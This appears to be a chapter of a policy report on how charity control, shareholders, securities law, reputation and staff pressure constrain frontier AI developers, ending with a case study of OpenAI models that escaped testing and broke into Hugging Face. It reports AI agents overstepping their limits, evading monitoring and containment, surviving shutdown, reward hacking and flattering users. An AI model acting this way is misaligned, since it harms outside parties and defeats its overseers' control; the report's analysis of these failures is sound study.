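OpenAI began as a charity, and a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints all the company's directors and can remove them at any time. On paper, this gives the foundation more power than Anthropic's trust has. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest.

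The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained more than a requirement that directors put the mission first on safety and security. A safety committee of the foundation can require safeguards and halt a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair can observe the company's board meetings but may not sit on that board. OpenAI also agreed to give Delaware advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

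These conditions give a public official grounds to intervene, which Anthropic's structure does not. They rest on the states' general powers over charities, so they would survive the repeal of every AI safety law. Anthropic was never a charity, and the attorneys general had no similar occasion to negotiate with it.

The foundation has two weaknesses as a supervisor. Its board and the company's board began with almost the same members, so in most cases the directors were supervising themselves. The agreement required only two of the foundation's directors to be people who were not also on the company's board, and it allowed a year to meet that requirement. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, who hold no stock in the company they oversee, the foundation also has a large financial interest. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, and the more OpenAI earns, the more the foundation can spend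 on its charitable work.

Legal control may also fail when someone tries to use it. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's charity dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The board had not explained its reasons well, so the episode is an imperfect test of whether a board could stop a dangerous release, but it showed that an investor without a vote on the board could help to defeat directors who had the legal right to act.

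Both companies are public benefit corporations, which must balance shareholders' financial interests with those of the people they affect and with a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could make some investors pay less for the stock. Anthropic still priced its shares above the expected range, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion, so any such effect was small (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*). The duty is hard to enforce because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over it, and at a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. A town could not sue on this basis if an AI agent disabled its water supply. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did in 2024.

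### Why shareholders may favour a gamble

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose what they paid for their shares but do not owe the company's debts. If a model causes a disaster, they bear the fall in the share price, the legal costs and any damages the company can afford. Victims, their insurers and taxpayers bear the rest.

This can make a bad risk look attractive. Suppose that skipping three months of tests would bring the $730 billion developer from the earlier examples an extra $20 billion if nothing went wrong, but carry a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm.

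- The shareholders' expected gain is 99% of $20 billion, or $19.8 billion.
- Their expected loss is 1% of $730 billion, or $7.3 billion. They come out $12.5 billion ahead.
- The expected harm to everyone is 1% of $5 trillion, or $50 billion. Society comes out $30.2 billion behind.

The gamble would lose investors money on average only if the company were worth more than $1.98 trillion. Anthropic listed below that value, and Alphabet is well above it. Real investors don't know these probabilities, and many would refuse to risk a disaster for money. The example shows only that investors' financial interest doesn't reliably favour caution, even if courts make the company pay everything it has.

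*Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), by the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman, proposed that shareholders cover any damages a company can't pay, each in proportion to their holding. Under this rule, someone who owned 0.001% of the developer above would owe up to $43 million after the $5 trillion disaster. Investors would then scrutinize safety closely, but no American legislature has adopted the idea for large companies.

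### Investors who own a piece of everything

There is a good argument, however, that most large investors should want a developer to take fewer risks than its other shareholders want. These investors, such as pension and index funds, own shares in thousands of companies, so a catastrophe would damage their whole portfolio. Madison Condon argued in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020) that diversified investors have a similar financial reason to make oil companies cut emissions.

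In the example, an investor who owns the same percentage of every listed company would oppose skipping the tests if the disaster took more than $1.25 trillion off the value of the other companies, because a 1% chance of that loss cancels the $12.5 billion gain. That is about 2% of a stock market worth $60 trillion. The threshold is lower if the developer would take business from rivals that the investor also owns. If half of the extra $20 billion came from them, a loss of $260 billion elsewhere would be enough.

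The theory predicts that diversified investors should oppose many gambles that a developer's other shareholders would accept. Diversified investors would still ignore some of the harm. For example, a pandemic that killed a million retired people might do little lasting damage to share prices.

Shareholder votes give this theory little support so far. Shareholders of large technology companies voted on several AI proposals in 2025, and none passed at Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta or Microsoft. The best-known earlier result was at Apple, where 37.5% voted in 2024 for a report on its use of AI. Most proposals have concerned issues like training data, discrimination or targeted advertising, so a fund could vote against all of them and still worry about catastrophes.

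Founders' control makes shareholder vote totals hard to interpret. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* mentions Zuckerberg's extra voting rights at Meta as a model for founder control. With 61% of the votes, he could defeat a proposal in 2025 or 2026 even if every other shareholder supported it. If a proposal got 14% of all votes and Zuckerberg voted against it, 36% of the other votes (14 out of 39) were in favour.

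The 2026 votes are weaker evidence than those of 2025, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made it easier for companies to keep shareholder proposals off the ballot. Its staff had usually judged whether a company had a valid reason to exclude a proposal. In November 2025 they announced that they would stop doing so for most requests during the coming season, and would not object if the company said it had a reasonable basis for excluding the proposal. At Anthropic, people who bought shares in the IPO can't submit a proposal before November 2027, because a long-standing federal rule requires them to have held their shares for at least a year.

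The largest fund managers' votes are a better test, because these managers come closest to owning everything. In the year to June 2025, BlackRock supported fewer than 2% of the environmental and social proposals it voted on, the category that usually includes proposals about AI. Vanguard supported none in the United States. Both say that many proposals are too prescriptive or ask for things the company already does, and both raise concerns with companies in private. Even so, investors who were using their votes to prevent damage across their portfolios would not vote this way.

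Diversified investors may well have an interest in preventing catastrophes, but the fund managers who vote their shares have little incentive to act on it. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst gave a likely explanation in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019). A fund manager pays for research and campaigning, while its clients and other managers' clients get nearly all the benefit. If a manager charges 0.05% a year and its efforts save its clients $1 billion, it earns an extra $500,000 a year, which would hardly pay for a small team of AI specialists.

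### What securities law adds

A company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors about material risks. Anthropic's risk factors ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also said that its own models write much of its code and safety research, so misaligned behaviour inside the company could lead to models operating outside its control. The company expects that its ability to measure alignment may also decline, because models have become better at concealing their objectives (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

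Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that its autonomous agents could expose it to large and unpredictable legal claims if they caused harm while acting for users, and that its contracts might not protect it (Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents In IPO Filing*). Outsiders can learn from this filing, for which Anthropic is legally responsible, that a leading developer does not know who will pay when an agent breaks into a system or empties a bank account.

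Legal liability for false statements makes a prospectus more credible than a blog post. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can recover losses if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or misleading omission, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If Anthropic's shares fell from $83 to $60 because of such a falsehood, buyers of all 1.127 billion shares could claim up to about $26 billion. Investors who buy later, or who buy shares in a private company such as OpenAI in 2025, can sue for fraud, but they have to show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

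Warning investors about risks does not fully protect a company from investor lawsuits. In 2018 Alphabet told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed, although it had found a flaw that exposed the private data of Google+ users. A federal appeals court let the investors' suit proceed in 2021, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. An AI developer could face the same kind of claim if it warned that its models might escape when it knew that one already had.

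The SEC accused Boeing of misleading investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after two crashes that killed 346 people, and the company paid $200 million in 2022. Shareholders had separately sued the directors for failing to monitor safety. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle, but the money went to Boeing, not to the passengers' families. Delaware courts expect directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee risks as central as aircraft safety, and would probably treat catastrophic risk at an AI developer the same way. A board can usually meet that standard by setting up a reporting system and monitoring it.

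Investor suits give a listed developer a stronger reason to be truthful about safety than most pledges do. But they compensate only shareholders, for the fall in the share price. They are least useful after the worst disasters, because American bankruptcy law ranks shareholders' fraud claims below those of victims and other creditors. Like the consumer suits over OpenAI's safety claims, they penalise false statements rather than dangerous conduct. Once Anthropic has warned investors about its agents, an investor who loses money because of one will find it harder to claim they were misled.

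The government does not check whether the risks companies disclose to investors are acceptable. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notice that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor judged whether the document is accurate or adequate. Securities law would let the company tell investors that an agent might cause a disaster and release it unchanged the next day.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but omits its risks to everyone else. He wants the company to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" on those. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic already has to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects, but he says its reports so far describe effort rather than results. A fuller statement would help outsiders judge the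 company, but Anthropic would still decide what to do about the risks.

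## Reputation with customers, staff and the public

Anyone can read a company's prospectus, including customers and members of the public who will never own its shares. If what they learn makes them trust the company less, it may suffer a reputational penalty, which is the value it loses through that distrust, beyond any fines and damages.

A company suffers this penalty only if people learn what it did, mind enough to act, and have somewhere else to go. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual sales skips an important safety test. If customers who account for 30% of its sales hear about it, a tenth of them mind enough to leave, and half of those can find a good replacement, the company loses 1.5% of its sales, or $300 million a year. If the customers who hear about it account for only 1% of sales, the loss is $10 million a year.

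### Why fraud costs more trust than pollution

Economists estimate reputational penalties from share prices. They measure how much market value a company loses when its misconduct becomes public, subtract what it will probably pay in fines, damages and clean-up costs, and attribute the rest to lost trust.

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) applied this method to 585 companies that American regulators had pursued for false accounts. It also subtracted the part of each fall that corrected an inflated share price. Lost reputation still made up two-thirds of the total loss and was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. At that ratio, a company that paid $20 million in penalties would lose over $150 million more because investors, customers and suppliers no longer trusted it.

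The results for pollution were very different. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental law lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, which leaves little or nothing to attribute to reputation. According to a summary of the paper by the asset manager Mirova, they studied 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, measured share prices over two days around the first press report, and had documented fines for 148 of the cases. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and got the same answer. With more recent data, share prices fell less and the average reputational penalty was still statistically insignificant. That doesn't prove the penalty was zero, and the average may hide a few companies that suffered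 badly.

This is probably because of who is harmed. A company that falsifies its accounts deceives investors and lenders whose money it will need later, and they can charge more for that money or refuse to provide it. A factory that poisons a river mostly harms people who, like the resident in the water attack, buy nothing from the company responsible and so have no business to withdraw.

Customers sometimes punish a company for harming other people. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, sales at BP's American petrol stations fell by about 4% for a month, according to a 2020 study by the economists Lint Barrage, Eric Chyn and Justine Hastings. But the spill was on television every night, and the study found that BP's earlier advertising about its environmental record had reduced the spill's effect on its prices.

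Wehrly's *CEJS Fellowship Summary* concludes that legal penalties matter more where reputational penalties are small. Under the no-regulation baseline, both kinds of penalty are hard to impose for the worst AI harms.

### Faults that users can and can't see

Customers can get a fault corrected quickly if they notice it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model most ChatGPT users had, and people soon complained that it flattered them and praised terrible ideas. Some posted conversations in which it applauded a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

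The update had passed OpenAI's own checks. Some expert testers had told the company that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and users in a trial liked the update. OpenAI later admitted that it had no specific test for flattery. It also said that it had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, so customers had helped to cause the problem as well as to get it fixed.

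Reputational pressures don't always push companies in the safer direction. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, but restored the old model for paying users within days because so many people missed it. Later that month, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over their son's conversations with GPT-4o.

Customers were less likely to notice the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers than the flattery. The company's own staff missed the gap for eleven months, and hardly any customer would have had a reason to test the classifiers. A customer who happened to find the gap would have had little selfish reason to leave, because it didn't make Claude any worse at writing code or summarising documents.

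Customers sometimes do the harm themselves. In January 2026 users of xAI's chatbot Grok got it to make sexualised images of real women and children, most of whom had presumably never used it. xAI first restricted image generation on its social network to paying subscribers. It announced a block on editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing only after Indonesia and Malaysia had cut off access to Grok and British regulators had opened an investigation. Public anger mattered, but much of it reached xAI through governments. Public opinion would be a much weaker threat if voters couldn't ask for a law or an investigation.

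### The ChatGPT boycott of 2026

The best-measured customer backlash against a frontier developer began at the end of February 2026, after OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems. OpenAI took the place of Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

On Saturday 28 February, American users removed the ChatGPT app at almost four times the previous day's rate, according to Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge amidst deal with US Department of War* (2026). Removals from then until 3 March averaged three times the level of the previous 30 days. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews of the app in Apple's app store rose by 775% that Saturday. Downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13% that day while Claude's rose by 51%, and Claude passed ChatGPT in daily US downloads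 for the first time (The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows*).

These figures describe daily flows, which can jump without much effect on the total number of users. If one user in a thousand normally removes the app each day, a 295% increase raises that to about four in a thousand. None of the figures shows how many people came back.

A campaign called QuitGPT was already under way. Its organisers objected to political donations by OpenAI's leaders and to the company's government contracts (TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*). They said more than 700,000 people had pledged to cancel $20-a-month subscriptions, a number nobody has independently verified (Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT*). By March they claimed 2.5 million signatures (The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to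 Kill a ChatGPT?*).

If 700,000 subscribers had really cancelled for a year, OpenAI would have lost $168 million, less than 1% of the $20 billion a year the company said it was earning by the end of 2025. Even if all 2.5 million signatories had been paying customers and had left, the loss would have been $600 million, or 3%.

ChatGPT kept growing despite the boycott. It had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion across the company in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. Google's Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users to more than a billion over roughly the same period, according to PPC Land's report of Alphabet's October results. ChatGPT might have grown faster without the boycott, but that would be hard to prove. Three weeks before the Pentagon deal, *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan,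 2026) reported that the app was losing ground to Gemini, so a later loss of market share can't be attributed simply to public anger.

The boycott is also only indirect evidence about catastrophic risk. OpenAI had announced its decision, the moral issue was easy to understand, and customers could easily switch to a rival that had just refused similar terms. None of this applies when a company badly runs a test of whether its model can help make a virus.

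### What employees know and can do

Employees are better informed than customers or the public. They may know that a manager cut a test short or overruled a warning, and a company can't easily replace someone who knows how to train a frontier model.

Events at OpenAI in May 2024 showed both the strength and the limits of pressure from staff. Jan Leike, who co-led the team for controlling superhuman AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic later that month. Vox then revealed that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed a promise never to criticise the company. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the condition within days of the report, but it did not rebuild Leike's team, which it had broken up. Resignations like Leike's inform the public,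 but they also leave fewer cautious people inside the company.

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. In response, Google decided not to renew the contract and pledged not to build AI for weapons, but it deleted that pledge in February 2025. A year later, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

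Telling an outsider about a danger is riskier than resigning. Many American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but under the baseline taking a large risk with a model may be legal, so these laws may not protect someone who reports it. California's SB 53 now protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers, but that protection would disappear with the other AI-specific rules. Contracts can also keep people quiet. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) calls Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but undermined by the company's "active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement".

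Employees also own shares, so they gain when their company grows. Probably the most effective use of staff power at any frontier developer came in November 2023, when nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back the chief executive it had dismissed.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that evening, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026). Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

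The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It doesn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* adds that the signatories disagree among themselves.

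AI labs point to the pressure not to slow down unless others do, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

Employees are unusually well placed to break this deadlock because they are spread across all the companies. If key researchers everywhere agreed not to train a model beyond some limit until an outside team had checked its safeguards, none of the companies whose staff took part would fall behind the others by waiting. The July statement contains no threat to withhold work in this way. Many executives also signed it, so it was closer to a joint request from staff and management to the government than to pressure from staff on management.

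That also makes its effect hard to judge. OpenAI endorsed the statement and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. In November and December, OpenAI and Anthropic then discussed measurable limits on capability. But the Future of Life Institute notes that both companies had already endorsed the option of slowing down if their competitors stopped too, under identical and verifiable terms. The statement may have made it easier for executives to argue for limits, but no company is known to have delayed a model because its employees signed.

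### Two public ratings

Most customers will never read a safety framework, so any reputation for safety depends on someone else doing the reading and testing. The Future of Life Institute tries to do this with its index, now in its fourth edition. For the Summer 2026 version, it collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies across 37 indicators, and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The overall score is an average on the American university scale, where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0.

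| Company | Grade, Winter 2025 | Grade, Summer 2026 | Score | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

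"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's. Nobody did better than D+.

The index's broad ranking is believable and roughly agrees with SaferAI's scoring of written frameworks. Small differences in grade mean little. OpenAI, for example, fell from C+ to C by missing the 2.3 boundary by 0.02. The experts chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed. Companies also score higher for disclosing more, and some indicators reflect the Institute's own campaigns more than they measure danger, such as whether a company answered the Institute's survey or endorsed the October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the Institute organised.

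The security company Gray Swan tests the models themselves and publishes results from 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. It puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repetitions of each variant (Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

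OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0%, so a company's name is a poor guide to how a model will behave. Faisal points out that the margins of error are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also cheated in 4.1% of runs, the range is 1.2% to 7.8%. The order changes on other tests. For example, the newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

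Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety committee. Given his role and the fact that OpenAI's models scored highest for honesty on tasks, it would be good for someone else to repeat the test, though this is not evidence that the scores are wrong.

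Safeguards that score well can still leave a lot of risk. GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against biological misuse failed on 2.9% of single attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 24 times would have about a 51% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.971<sup>24</sup>). Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer may ban the account first, but Gray Swan found that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

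There is no good evidence yet that a low score has hurt any company. The tracker is four days old. The index is older, but Google DeepMind got a C in both of the latest editions while Gemini gained 350 million monthly users. Meta climbed two places partly by publishing a more detailed framework, but approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States gave it other reasons to do so.

Ratings are most likely to affect sales when they measure harm to the buyer. A hospital choosing an AI agent has good reason to prefer one that cheats in 1% of runs over one that cheats in 50%, since its own patients and records are at stake. It has much less reason to care that GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards fail on 2.9% of attempts and Gemini 4 Neon's on 6.2%, because its staff won't ask for help making biological weapons.

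## How these pressures acted after the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

Gray Swan's benchmarks show how models behave in simulated settings. In July 2026 the public learned of a real failure. OpenAI models undergoing internal security tests had left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and data for 18 million users. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure how well they could hack, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the intrusion mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

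OpenAI was then under almost every pressure described so far. It had made public pledges, written a safety framework and bought insurance. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and had roughly a billion users. No federal law set safety rules for its tests, though California's SB 53 had been in force since January.

### Three warnings before the intrusion

Most of the dates in the table come from *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which reconstructs them from OpenAI's disclosures.

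| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet against the rules, but does not shut anything down |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | Another alert shows that agents have taken control of an internal OpenAI tool |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after partial repairs |
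| 10–13 July | About 700 agents take part in the intrusion into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose models were responsible |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI confirms that the models were its own and says so publicly the next day |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research models, halts training and then finds one version still running |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its final technical report |

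The first warning came 45 days before the intrusion. OpenAI has since admitted that some of the early warnings "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The California Attorney General says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

The known damage was limited. The agents copied four private code repositories and reached some internal data and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses. OpenAI later found that its agents had also entered four other outside services.

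### Two pauses and a new set of controls

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, but smaller runs and product work continued. Under new rules announced with the pause, automated monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the run (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

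This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June. Staff investigated a real alert that day and let the test continue. Under the new rule, they could have continued only if they had found that the alert was false. OpenAI said the new controls would increase the computing power needed for parts of its training by an average of 20%. If that increase applied to an entire $500 million training run, it would add $100 million to the cost.

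OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had another reason to stop, because its unreleased model Astra, which had no part in the intrusion, seemed to have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety framework. OpenAI had committed to pausing development at that level while it worked out further safeguards. It confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, and customers were using the model by 11 September. This is probably the best example so far of a framework's threshold delaying a frontier model. But the delay lasted only weeks, and OpenAI already risked a fine under SB 53 if it breached its own framework.

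The August controls did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment and OpenAI's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October, and during the pause it delayed a new product, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" because the company had to balance the model's greater persistence against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

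On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a risk is under control. Operators of aircraft and nuclear plants already use them. A safety case for a training run might argue that the model cannot reach the internet, that monitors would notice if it did, and that staff could then stop it in time, with test results for each claim. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because nobody yet knows how to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation.

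By late October OpenAI was training its frontier models in offline environments and using its strongest models to attack the barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* acknowledges that the attacking models still found weaknesses, including new routes to the internet. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the company could now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That is an improvement on July, when OpenAI found a version still running nine days after confirming what had happened. However, a faster response to an order does not address the problem on 27 June, which was that nobody gave one.

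OpenAI runs all these controls itself. On 16 November it began a pilot in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the pilot includes procedures for settling disputes, declaring conflicts of interest and publishing findings. The pilot could give the public much better information than a company's own report, but it is voluntary, so OpenAI can presumably end it at any time.

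### Hugging Face asked for computing power instead of damages

Hugging Face behaved more like a partner to OpenAI than a threat, although an injured party with a strong claim is supposed to be one of the main threats to a careless developer. When OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised its help in investigating and repairing the damage, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page account of the attack.

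On 25 July, after meeting OpenAI executives, Delangue publicly asked the company for $100 million worth of computing power so that people who use Hugging Face could build cyber defences (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). He also asked OpenAI to release the agents' complete activity records for researchers to study. He was not asking for cash or threatening to sue (The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*). It is unclear whether OpenAI has granted either request.

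Delangue asked for the $100 million as a public contribution to security, not as the cost of repairing his company's servers, so the sum is a poor measure of Hugging Face's losses. A court awarding damages for negligence would have started from the repair cost, which was probably much smaller.

Hugging Face also had commercial reasons to avoid a long fight. By 3 September it had agreed to sell itself to Nvidia for $13 billion, according to Fortune (2026), which also lists OpenAI as a major Nvidia customer. There is no evidence that this influenced Delangue, but a victim that does business with the developer, or soon will, is less likely to pursue a claim than a stranger with medical bills to pay.

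### Insurers, investors and customers

OpenAI's clearest financial cost was the investigation, in which staff used 3 million hours of computing on specialised AI chips to search more than 7 billion logs. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports estimates from three infrastructure experts that this computing was worth between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure is less than seven hours of revenue at the $20 billion a year OpenAI was earning by the end of 2025, and the company may have diverted the computing power from its research. The time lost to the pauses was probably far more expensive, but OpenAI has not published a figure.

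Forlini reports no reaction from insurers, which is unsurprising because Hugging Face had not made a claim. Insurers also will not have to pay for the California suit described below, because state law forbids them to cover penalties or restitution in unfair-competition cases that the attorney general brings.

Investors had more at stake. Forlini argues that OpenAI's handling of the incident would probably affect its share price at its initial public offering. That would give executives a good reason to look candid and careful. But Forlini doesn't estimate the effect, and OpenAI had no public share price at the time, so nobody could measure a fall.

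Customers kept buying from OpenAI after the intrusion, which hurt another company and left ChatGPT working as well as before. In September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because so many people were using Astra that it was running short of computing power (Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Its finance chief attributed growth in users to lower prices, according to a briefing carried with The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Some customers may have left over the intrusion without being noticed, because a better model and a price cut were attracting new ones. But there is no sign of a surge in app removals like the one that followed OpenAI's Pentagon deal.

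Staff pressure is harder to assess. Siddiqui links Altman's interest in a joint slowdown with rival developers partly to resignations and public warnings from former researchers. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. If OpenAI fired them for those warnings, other employees will have learned that raising alarms can get them fired.

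### Two suits under California law

The advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Hugging Face is not a party to the case. LASST relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties sue over a business practice that breaks another law, in this case the state's anti-hacking statute, if they lost money or property because of it. LASST says the intrusion forced it to divert staff and money from other work. California's supreme court accepted a similar loss from a doctors' association in 2023, so the argument is credible.

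LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI from knowingly entering other people's computers without permission, directly or through its agents. It is not seeking damages, which a private party could not get under this law anyway. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face*).

The hardest part of LASST's case will probably be proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly". LASST argues that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the intrusion either knowingly or "in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI can answer that none of its staff knew the agents were attacking Hugging Face. A California law, AB 316, stops a defendant from avoiding liability by arguing that its AI acted on its own, but it does not establish what any person knew. The warnings in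 May, June and early July are therefore central, because they show that staff knew agents were breaking the rules, though not necessarily that the agents would attack another company.

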